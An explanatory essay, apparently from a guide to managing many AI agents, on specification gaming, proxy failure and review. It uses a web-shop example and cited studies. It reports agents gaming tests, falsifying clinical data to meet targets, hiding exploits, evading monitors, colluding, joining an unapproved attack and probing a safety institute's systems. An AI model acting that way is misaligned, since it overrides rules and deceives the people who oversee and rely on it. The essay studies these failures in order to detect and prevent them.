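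In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software flaws, some of which were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated with one another even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined an unapproved attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, believes the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, although its investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools to analyse the records.

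Agents communicate less in Cursor's final design because workers report only to their planner. This slows the spread of good ideas as well as bad ones. If one of the shop's agents discovers that an advertising script delays every page, the others keep compressing photos until a planner reads the report and changes their tasks. The owner could add a shared list of confirmed facts, such as "the advertising script adds 1.8 seconds", and have a program check each measurement before other agents see it. The harness has to enforce the limits on communication, because agents that are only told not to communicate can still use every other channel.

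She should also give agents an acceptable way to fail. Some pages may never load in under two seconds, for instance because the supplier's server is too slow. An agent that can report this and move on to another page has less reason to look for a way around the test, or to ask the other 199 agents to help it find one.

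## Checking whether agents pursue the goal or only its measure

Even an agent with an acceptable way to fail may raise its score without helping anyone. If the web shop's 200 agents report that every page now loads in under two seconds, the owner still has to find out whether her customers and her business are better off.

### Four faults that look alike

If they aren't better off, one of these faults is probably the cause:

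| Fault | Example in the web shop | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| The specification leaves out an attribute | The agents deleted the script that counts visitors, which customers don't use but the marketing staff do | Everything the owner measures improves, and something else gets worse |
| The specification measures an attribute badly | The server sends the speed test a bare page, so the test shows one second while customers wait four | Another way of timing the pages gives a different result |
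| The specification is correct, but the agent doesn't adopt it | The owner asked which pages are still slow, and an agent answers "none" without running the test | The test fails when she runs it herself |
| Individual measures don't add up to the group's goal | Each agent puts its ten pages in the server's fast memory and pushes out another agent's pages | Every agent's own result is good, but the site as a whole is slow |

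Omitted attributes, bad measures and measures that don't together capture the goal lead to proxy failure. An agent that ignores a correct specification is a different problem, because the owner's test reveals the failure if it is run honestly.

Each fault also needs a different repair. The owner can add the missing attribute, replace the test, or score agents by their effect on the whole site. If the specification was already correct, rewriting it may not help, and the owner may have to enforce it outside the model or use another model.

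The faults can occur together, as when an agent ignores a written rule to pass a bad test. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) instead divides reward hacking into six categories, such as exploiting bugs in the environment and interfering with the mechanism that issues the reward. Those categories help people recognise an exploit, but the owner can't tell from them which part of her instructions to repair.

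### What happens to an attribute left out

Every specification leaves something out, for much the same reasons that contracts do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an omission does serious harm.

Suppose an agent has 12 hours to divide among a site's speed, correctness and security, and the value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours on each help more than later ones. An even split gives the highest total value, √4 + √4 + √4 = 6. If the agent's score covers only speed and correctness, it scores highest by spending six hours on each and none on security. Compared with the even split, this raises the score from 4 to √6 + √6 ≈ 4.9 but lowers the total value from 6 to 4.9.

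The agent may do some good before it does harm. If it starts from a plan with eight hours on security, moving some of them to speed and correctness is an improvement:

| Hours on security | Agent's score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The score rises all the way down the table, so an owner who watches only the score can't tell when the agent has gone too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the score covers only the first two. The total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two of the four attributes the score covers.

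In their general model, the principal values L attributes and the agent's score depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Improving an attribute uses up some of a limited resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved two theorems:

- If the agent's work settles into a final state, every attribute outside the score ends at its lowest possible level. As long as one of them is above that level, the agent can trade some of it for a higher score.
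- Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, whatever level of value the principal names, she ends up at or below it if an attribute outside the score can fall far enough.

Under some technical assumptions, the condition in the second theorem holds when each attribute has diminishing returns on the resources it uses. The theorem doesn't depend on which attributes the score includes or how the agent raises the score.

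The web shop only partly meets these assumptions. Its attributes compete for the same two seconds of loading time. But the agent in the model keeps raising its score for as long as it can, whereas the shop's agents gain nothing by cutting a page's loading time from 1.9 seconds to one, so they have a strong reason to sacrifice other things only while a page is too slow. The agent in the model also gives no weight to anything outside its score, while a language model often protects things that nobody mentioned.

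How far an attribute can fall matters too. In the 12-hour example, security can't get less than zero hours, so the owner still gets a value of 4.9. If spending no time on security led to the theft of her customer list, she could lose far more than she gained in speed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for a score that omits things the owner values. The first is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute constant. A higher score then always means more value, but the owner needs a way to protect things she hasn't thought of. The second is for her to update the score regularly so that it covers the attributes where extra resources currently bring her the most value. This guarantees an improvement if the agent wastes nothing and makes only small changes between updates.

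### Rewarding a step as if it were the goal

A score can reward the wrong behaviour even if it covers everything the owner wants. Suppose the owner gives an agent 100 points for each page it fixes and, because testing is useful, 5 points for each test it runs. A fix takes 40 minutes and a test takes one minute. Fixing pages earns 2.5 points a minute and testing earns 5, so an agent that maximises its score will keep running tests and never fix a page.

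*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a theorem about this kind of error. In its example, the reward for an intermediate step is also one-twentieth of the reward for the real goal. After reaching the goal, an agent must spend a very long time elsewhere, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step. The owner can avoid this problem by giving no points for tests, since an agent that needs them to fix pages will run them anyway.

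### Choosing the best of many attempts

A measure with small random errors can mislead the owner more when she has many attempts to choose from. Suppose 200 agents each write five versions of a page template, and she keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the version's true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

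The best of 1,000 versions then scores about 4.6 on average. Value and error contribute equally to the differences between scores, so about half of the winner's score is luck and its actual value is only about 2.3. That is still a large gain for the owner from having 1,000 versions.

Now suppose that one version in 1,000 triggers a bug that makes the speed test return a score of 100, whatever the template is worth. With only a few versions, the bug will probably not appear. With thousands, it almost certainly will, and the owner will then choose a version that is no better than average:

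| Versions | Best score without the bug | True value without the bug | Average true value if the bug can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The bug is a simple stand-in for a heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied accepting only attempts that score above a threshold and continually raising that threshold. They proved that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the accepted attempts eventually become no better than average, but that if the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted attempts grows without limit.

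The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper is mainly about training. Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour while training it to earn a higher reward. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can stay very close to that behaviour and earn an enormous reward without becoming any more useful.

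It isn't clear how often errors are heavy-tailed in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source programs that score language models' answers, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also acknowledge that error and value are probably not independent, although several of their theorems require them to be.

More agents make more attempts, so one of them is more likely to find the measure's worst flaw. Unlike random attempts, capable agents may also look for the flaw deliberately and tell each other about it. The owner can limit the damage by capping the score, as Kwa and colleagues suggest for training. If every page that loads in under two seconds gets the same score, a page that falsely reports zero seconds no longer beats one that really loads in 1.8. The false report still passes, though, so the owner should also look closely at any result that seems too good.

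### When a measure can't mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is completely safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy and a true goal hackable if there are two policies, or ways of acting, that the two rank in opposite orders:

true value(π) > true value(π′), but proxy value(π) < proxy value(π′)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

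The first proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also choose at random, one policy might clean only the attic, 60 per cent of the time, and score 0.6 on both measures. Another might clean the attic 50 per cent of the time and the kitchen always. This second policy is better for the owner, scoring 1.5 on the true measure, but it scores only 0.5 on the proxy, which doesn't count the kitchen.

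Skalse and colleagues proved that, among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them in the same order as the true goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The same condition applies when considering only policies with nearly the highest possible score.

They also proved that any finite set of policies has a useful unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this result by adding a condition that excludes sets of policies that differ along only a single line. If the owner chooses among five finished templates, some simplified measure can therefore rank them safely, though the one she has chosen may not. If agents can edit whatever they like, she shouldn't expect any simplified measure to be completely safe.

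Under this strict definition, a proxy is hackable even if the only disagreement concerns policies that no agent would ever try. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more lenient test. Optimising a proxy counts as reward hacking only if it makes the true result worse than under a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. For the owner, the natural baseline is the shop before the agents started. If the agents sped up 1,500 pages honestly and faked the other 500, the site may be better than before, so this definition might not count the result as reward hacking, even though the owner would want to know about the faked pages.

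### A compiler built to pass its tests

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes giving 16 agents a goal defined mostly by tests. The agents wrote a compiler for the C language, a program that turns C source code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini wanted it to be able to compile the core of the Linux operating system. He used no planner, so each agent chose its own next task, usually the most obvious one, and created a file to claim it.

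The project, published in February 2026, took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has about 100,000 lines of code, can build Linux for three types of processor, and passes 99 per cent of most compiler test suites. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. He concluded that the verifier must be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents solve the wrong problem.

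When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part. Even then, good results on individual files didn't guarantee a working system, because some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Carlini needed another test for these combinations.

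Passing the tests also concealed a shortcut. Carlini had asked for a compiler that didn't depend on other software. To start Linux on one type of processor, the agents' compiler had to produce code of at most 32 kilobytes, but its output exceeded 60. It therefore calls GCC for this step, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that only checks whether Linux starts wouldn't reveal the call to GCC.

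In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who built the Clang compiler, reviewed the code. He was generally impressed and compared it to the work of a strong team of undergraduates. But he found several design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs confirmed this.

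Lattner based his conclusion on an expert reading of the code, and he had no version built under different tests to compare it with. The agents may also have been unable to do better, since Carlini tried hard to remove several limitations and didn't fully succeed. Either way, a user who relied on the 99 per cent pass rate would have trusted the compiler too much.

### Tests that an honest agent can't pass

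It is usually hard to tell whether an agent solved a problem or only passed its tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by making honest success impossible. It takes programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might require a function to return 2 while a test expects 3. An agent that follows the description fails the tests, so any agent that passes has cheated.

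The agents worked on 103 short tasks and 349 larger ones based on real software projects, each in two versions. One version had a single test with a wrong expected value, and the other had two tests that required different results for the same input. The agents had instructions to stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the larger tasks with a single wrong value and on 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On the short tasks with a single wrong value, it cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others counted how often a test had called a function to give a different answer the second time, or created a value that compared as equal to anything.

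The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often agents cheated on the short tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent with loose instructions to 1 per cent with instructions to stop at a faulty test and not to shape its code around the tests. One of the loose prompts contributed to some of the cheating by requiring the agent both to follow the description and to pass every test, but the rate was still above 85 per cent with a prompt that didn't mention passing the tests. On the larger tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

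Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' working conditions. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved honestly. When agents could read the tests but not change them, they did better on the original tasks but could still cheat in other ways. Letting agents end the task and ask for a person reduced the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 54 to 9 per cent and of its o3 model from 49 to 12 per cent, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

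### Breaking a rule to reach a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break written rules when honest work would miss a target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and may invite only those who meet the medical criteria. Its user wants at least 50 invitations a day. The database has 30 eligible patients and 25 whose laboratory result is 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. One agent decided that the 25 results were probably typing errors, replaced them with lower numbers and met its target.

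This differs from the failures in AuthorizationBench, where agents did more than their user had permitted. Here the agent had permission to edit the files, but it falsified them to reach a target number. Its specification also correctly stated the medical criteria.

Every scenario comes in two versions. One demands the result ("we must ensure" it), and the other only describes a good result and why it matters. A revised version of the paper reports results for 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, GPT-5.5 had them in 21.2 per cent of runs and Grok 4.20 in 62.8 per cent. Nine of the 12 models had violations in at least 25 per cent of runs. In 50 pairs of runs, a model broke the rules only when the user demanded the result, but in 30 pairs it did so only when the user described it. An owner therefore can't prevent such violations just by describing the result instead of demanding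 it.

Newer models weren't reliably better than their predecessors. Five had lower violation rates and four had higher ones. The only changes too large to be chance were increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. The setting also mattered. Agents broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of runs when they checked data for a journal article, but in only 4.5 per cent when they did nearly the same work for a research grant.

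Li and colleagues warn that their figures don't predict how often agents misbehave in real use. They designed the scenarios to tempt agents, and they used the median of several language models' scores to decide what counted as a violation, without a person checking. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations, but with only 40 scenarios, its violation rate in similar ones could still be as high as 8.8 per cent.

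### One model with three time horizons

Cheating can make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness (METR, 2026). The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

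The result depended on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for cheating. Discarding those runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and R&D World reports that the confidence interval then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had supplied confidential information for the evaluation, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

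Several organisations have since published cheating rates for other models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thought the way developers trained a model mattered more.

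In October, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported results ranging from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In December, the AI security company Gray Swan published rates for 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

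These rates aren't comparable between tests, as the two figures for Claude Opus 5.5 show. But models differ widely within the same test, so the shop's owner may gain more by changing the model than by rewriting her instructions.

### Knowing the intent and exploiting the measure anyway

Some of the evidence suggests that a model can safely work from a loose goal if it understands what its principal wants. Models often meet requirements that nobody stated, and the best ones now rarely cheat, even in tests that tempt them to. A model that knows why the site's owner wants faster pages can work out that cheating on the speed test won't help her.

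But agents sometimes exploit a measure even when they seem to know they shouldn't. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 wrote a value that counted as equal to any text and explained in a code comment that this would satisfy the tests. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, 11 models committed violations, and each later judged between 61 and 96 per cent of its own violating runs to be unethical. This doesn't prove they recognised the problem while working, because they made these judgements using the complete record of the run and a scoring guide. When the AI Security Institute asked models about their cheating, the models called it wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

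Understanding can also help an agent justify a shortcut. In one ImpossibleBench task, Claude Opus 4.1 made the code do the opposite of what the task required and said it was keeping the software compatible with older versions. The model monitoring it accepted the explanation.

Knowing the intent probably helps an agent most when its instructions have a gap and filling it honestly works just as well. It helps less reliably when the agent can't reach the target honestly. Zhong et al. and Li et al. created this situation on purpose, but it also arises by accident. In the AI Security Institute's tests, one model tried to get into the institute's own systems during a task that a configuration error had made impossible. Some of the tasks behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were also impossible. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, which people can complete, so impossible targets aren't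 the only cause of cheating.

If each of the shop's 200 agents independently had only a 0.8 per cent chance of exploiting the measure, the chance that at least one did would be about 80 per cent. The owner can use a loose goal where a bad result would do little harm and be easy to see, but she needs other checks where it could do serious harm or go unnoticed.

### Checks that reveal the gap

The AI Security Institute's results show that asking agents whether they cheated is unreliable. Having another model read their work helps more, but it can miss a lot. In ImpossibleBench, monitor models caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on short tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on larger ones.

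A held-out test is one that the agents never see. The shop's agents could use a speed test that imitates one model of phone, while the owner keeps a hidden test that uses different phones, addresses and times of day. If 98 per cent of pages pass the agents' test and only 70 per cent pass hers, the agents have probably tailored the pages to their test. She shouldn't tell them which pages failed and then reuse the hidden test, because they would start working toward it too.

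Testing the winner again also shows how much of its score was luck. In the 1,000-template example, the best template scored 4.6, but it would average about 2.3 on a second test with independent errors. If both tests have the same bug, the score stays at 100, so the second test should work differently from the first. For example, the owner could record how long real customers wait.

A hidden speed test won't reveal a problem with an attribute she forgot to list. If the agents deleted the visitor-counting script, the pages will still pass every speed test she can think of. She is more likely to discover such a problem by asking the marketing staff, the people who pack orders and a few customers what has got worse. It helps if they haven't read her criteria, because they will then look beyond them.

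To find out whether the agents' individual results make the whole site fast, she should wait until all the agents have stopped and then time all 2,000 pages under normal traffic. Each agent's ten pages may be fast only while they are in the server's cache.

The owner can also plant impossible tasks. She might add 20 pages to the test copy and make them depend on a server with a built-in three-second delay that the agents aren't permitted to change. An honest agent reports that it can't speed these pages up, so any that pass the two-second test need an explanation. If agents cheat on 5 per cent of such pages, she has a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one case among the 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). Even if she catches none, the true rate of cheating could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

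The planted pages have to look like ordinary ones, because an agent that recognises one may behave well there and cheat elsewhere. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models are aware of monitoring and that evading it can be the most efficient way to get their reward. The test works better if the pages are slow for an ordinary reason, such as photos on the supplier's server, and are mixed in with the rest of the work.

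## Reviewing the work and revising the specification

Once a hidden test or a planted page has exposed a fault, the web shop's owner has to work out what caused it. Rewriting the instructions helps only if the instructions were the problem. She can find out cheaply by working in a loop:

1. Run five agents on a small part of the test copy.
2. Read every change they make, and the log around anything odd.
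3. Sort each fault by its cause.
4. Change the specification, or whatever else caused the fault.
5. Run the same pages again, then some new ones, before adding agents.

If each agent makes three changes a day and each change takes ten minutes to read, five agents give her two and a half hours of reading. Suppose the first day turns up four faults:

- **Missing outcome.** An agent deleted the script that counts visitors. Her instructions protected whatever customers use, but only the marketing staff use this script.
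- **Missing limit.** An agent bought a tool for $15 a month. The price was far below the $200 at which it had to ask, but the payments never end.
- **Missing fact.** An agent spent the day on the winter range, which goes off sale this week.
- **Model error.** An agent reported ten pages as fast without testing them, although the instructions told it to test every page.

To tell a gap in the instructions from a model error, she can ask whether a careful stranger with only those instructions might have done the same. A careful stranger could well have deleted the visitor counter, but wouldn't have reported tests that were never run. She can prevent false reports like this by having the harness run the tests itself.

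She also has to allow for luck when she checks a repair. If a fault appears in 20 per cent of runs, there is a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) that five runs in a row will be free of it even if her new sentence has no effect. For 14 runs, the chance is about 4 per cent. She should also rerun pages that were fine before, because adding a sentence can change how agents treat the existing ones.

Some faults appear only in larger groups of agents. For example, five agents with ten pages each won't fill the server's fast memory, but 200 will. If she goes from five agents to 50 and then to 200, she should expect to revise the instructions at each step.

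### One hundred hours of reading a day

Reading everything stops being possible well before the last step. With 200 agents, the same three changes a day come to

200 × 3 × 10 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

That would take 12 or 13 people who did nothing else all day.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder form of this problem at a software company, using the records of 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

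The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

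Reading less of the code did no obvious harm. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by a buildup of bug fixes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. They studied a single company that didn't limit spending on AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which also didn't show that people were reading less of the code.

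It isn't clear whether AI-written changes take longer to review. At this company, they took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's. People may give agents easier work, which would make a simple average misleading. The owner should time a few reviews before planning around ten minutes.

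### What 60 clean changes prove

She can read a random sample instead. Suppose she reads 60 of the day's 600 changes, which takes ten hours, and finds nothing wrong. If 5 per cent of all changes were faulty, she would get a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

She can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, after n clean changes the upper limit at this confidence is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, she needs about 300 clean changes, or 50 hours of reading. She can spread these over five days, but only if the instructions and the model stay the same. She has to restart the count after every revision, since the earlier changes came from agents with different instructions.

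A rate just under 5 per cent would still mean almost 30 faulty changes a day. The calculation also assumes that she notices every fault in the changes she reads. If she notices only half of them, she can conclude from 60 apparently clean changes only that the rate is below about 10 per cent.

Sampling protects her least against a rare fault that does great harm. If one of the 600 changes exposes customers' addresses, her sample has a 10 per cent chance of including it. If the sample misses it, she may see no faults and feel reassured. The calculation also gives every fault the same weight, so exposed addresses count no more than a crooked photo.

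She can use the same ten hours better by choosing some changes deliberately. A program can pick out every change that affects prices, the checkout, customer accounts or deletions. If there are 30 of these, she reads them all, then 30 more chosen at random from the other 570. If she finds no faults in the random 30, she can conclude only that the fault rate among the 570 is below about 10 per cent, but she no longer relies on chance to select the changes most likely to do serious harm. The program should select changes by the files they alter, not by the agent's description. A file that nobody thought risky can also cause harm, so she still needs backups and enforced limits.

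### Severe faults and hard-to-notice faults

A reviewer can also miss a severe fault that is right in front of her. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked experienced users which failures they thought they would notice. To find out what can go wrong, the researchers first collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for cases where an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect, and excluded those where the agent lacked the skill.

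The result is MANDATE, a list of 23 kinds of failure. A language model found 6,623 instances in 4,367 of the posts. The most common was continuing to run without making progress (15.4 per cent), followed by breaking an explicit instruction (13.0 per cent), departing from the expected course or an agreed plan (11.5 per cent) and misreporting what the agent had done (10.3 per cent).

Next, 73 people who often used agents each read five short scenarios, one for each of five kinds of failure. They rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Getting around a security control averaged 4.24 for seriousness, while misstating which tools the agent had averaged 1.83. Taking consequential actions without asking and claiming work the agent hadn't done were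 also rated serious and hard to notice.

These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody measured which failures the participants would have caught. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Those who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and easier to notice than those who merely found it plausible, so the pattern may partly reflect fear of the unfamiliar. Reddit users choose what to complain about, and most of the posts came from communities for programmers or people who run their own models. Of the 73 participants, 45 per cent worked in software engineering and 32 per cent in research, and two-thirds were between 25 and 34, so a shop's staff might judge the failures differently.

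When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After the participants read the scenarios, each kind had at least one person who reported experiencing it. The owner will probably hear more from her marketing staff if she shows them a list of examples than if she only asks whether anything has gone wrong.

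Participants who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing their instructions, which accounted for 36 per cent of their longer-term remedies. They tended to change permissions after an agent overstepped its authority, and they checked the work by hand after an agent gave false reports. One participant threw away everything an agent had done, redid the repair, and now compares the files before accepting any change instead of trusting the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues suggest that software should supply evidence such as screenshots or short replays. For the shop, the harness could attach a picture of each page before and after the edit, which might also shorten the ten minutes.

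### Treating instructions as evidence

The owner's specification will stay incomplete however often she revises it. In two proposals from reinforcement learning research, the agent treats the specification, like anything else its principal says or does, as evidence about the goal, and stays uncertain about the goal itself.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's preferences, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences she might have and updates these probabilities as it watches her act. Because they share the reward, she has a reason to teach the robot her preferences, and it has a reason to learn them.

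In their example, the two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples:

| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
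| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

If she were working alone, she would make two staples. With the robot watching, she does better to make one of each, which gives up 0.02 in value but shows the robot that she has almost no preference between them. An agent that expects people to act as if nobody were learning from them will therefore misread a good teacher. The shop's owner teaches this way if she repairs one product page and one blog post as examples, even though repairing a second product page would have brought in more sales.

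The theory's best pair of strategies requires the person and the robot to coordinate beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in practice. Calculating the strategies is also very demanding. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster method that doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still describes the general problem as intractable and solves it exactly only for one class of games.

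A more worrying objection is that the robot may be wrong about what people could want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that, in its model, a robot will disobey even the first order it gets if that order isn't the best one under any of the preferences it considers possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a single sign error in the robot's version of the reward can remove its reason to shut down when told to. So even an agent that is uncertain about the goal needs an off switch that works without its agreement.

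Behaviour may also have more than one explanation. If the owner leaves a page slow, she may not care, or she may not have noticed. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation won't settle such cases.

### A reward written without lava in mind

The second proposal starts from a reward that somebody has already written. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence about those situations and poor evidence about others. The agent infers the true goal with Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

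P(true goal | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true goal) × P(true goal)

The last factor is what the agent believed beforehand. For the other factor, the agent assumes that the designer probably chose a reward that works well in her tests:

P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

V measures how well the resulting behaviour in the tests serves the true goal. The parameter β represents how skilled the agent assumes the designer is, and at β = 0 the written reward carries no information.

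Suppose a designer tests a robot on maps with only dirt and grass, and chooses between a reward that favours dirt and one that favours grass. Let V be 2 if the robot keeps to the better surface and 0 if it doesn't, with β = 1. She picks the dirt reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, if dirt is better, and about 0.12 if grass is better. An agent that gave the two surfaces equal odds of being better before it received the dirt reward now assigns a probability of about 0.88 to dirt.

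The agent has learned nothing about lava, because no test map contained any. The robot would have behaved the same in the tests whatever the reward implied about lava, so V is the same whether lava is harmless or fatal. If the agent thought beforehand that lava had a 2 per cent chance of being fatal, it still does.

Now the robot comes to a lava field. Each step costs 1 and losing the robot costs 100. The way across takes five steps and the way around takes nine:

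| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava is fatal | Average at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across | −5 | −105 | −7 |
| Around | −9 | −9 | −9 |

An agent that maximises its average result over the possible goals crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent sample possible goals and choose the route with the best worst-case result across the sample. As long as the sample includes a goal in which lava is fatal, the agent goes around it.

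In their simulations, such robots entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when no sensor identified lava as a separate terrain. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward relied on a program that classified every square as one of the known terrains. The program could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. It also made it harder for the others to infer the true goal and how uncertain they should be about it.

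This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They list other limits. The goals the agent considers must include something close to the true goal. The agent must also solve a planning problem many times, which is feasible on a small grid but hard elsewhere. Finally, their model treats designers' errors as independent, whereas real designers may keep forgetting the same things.

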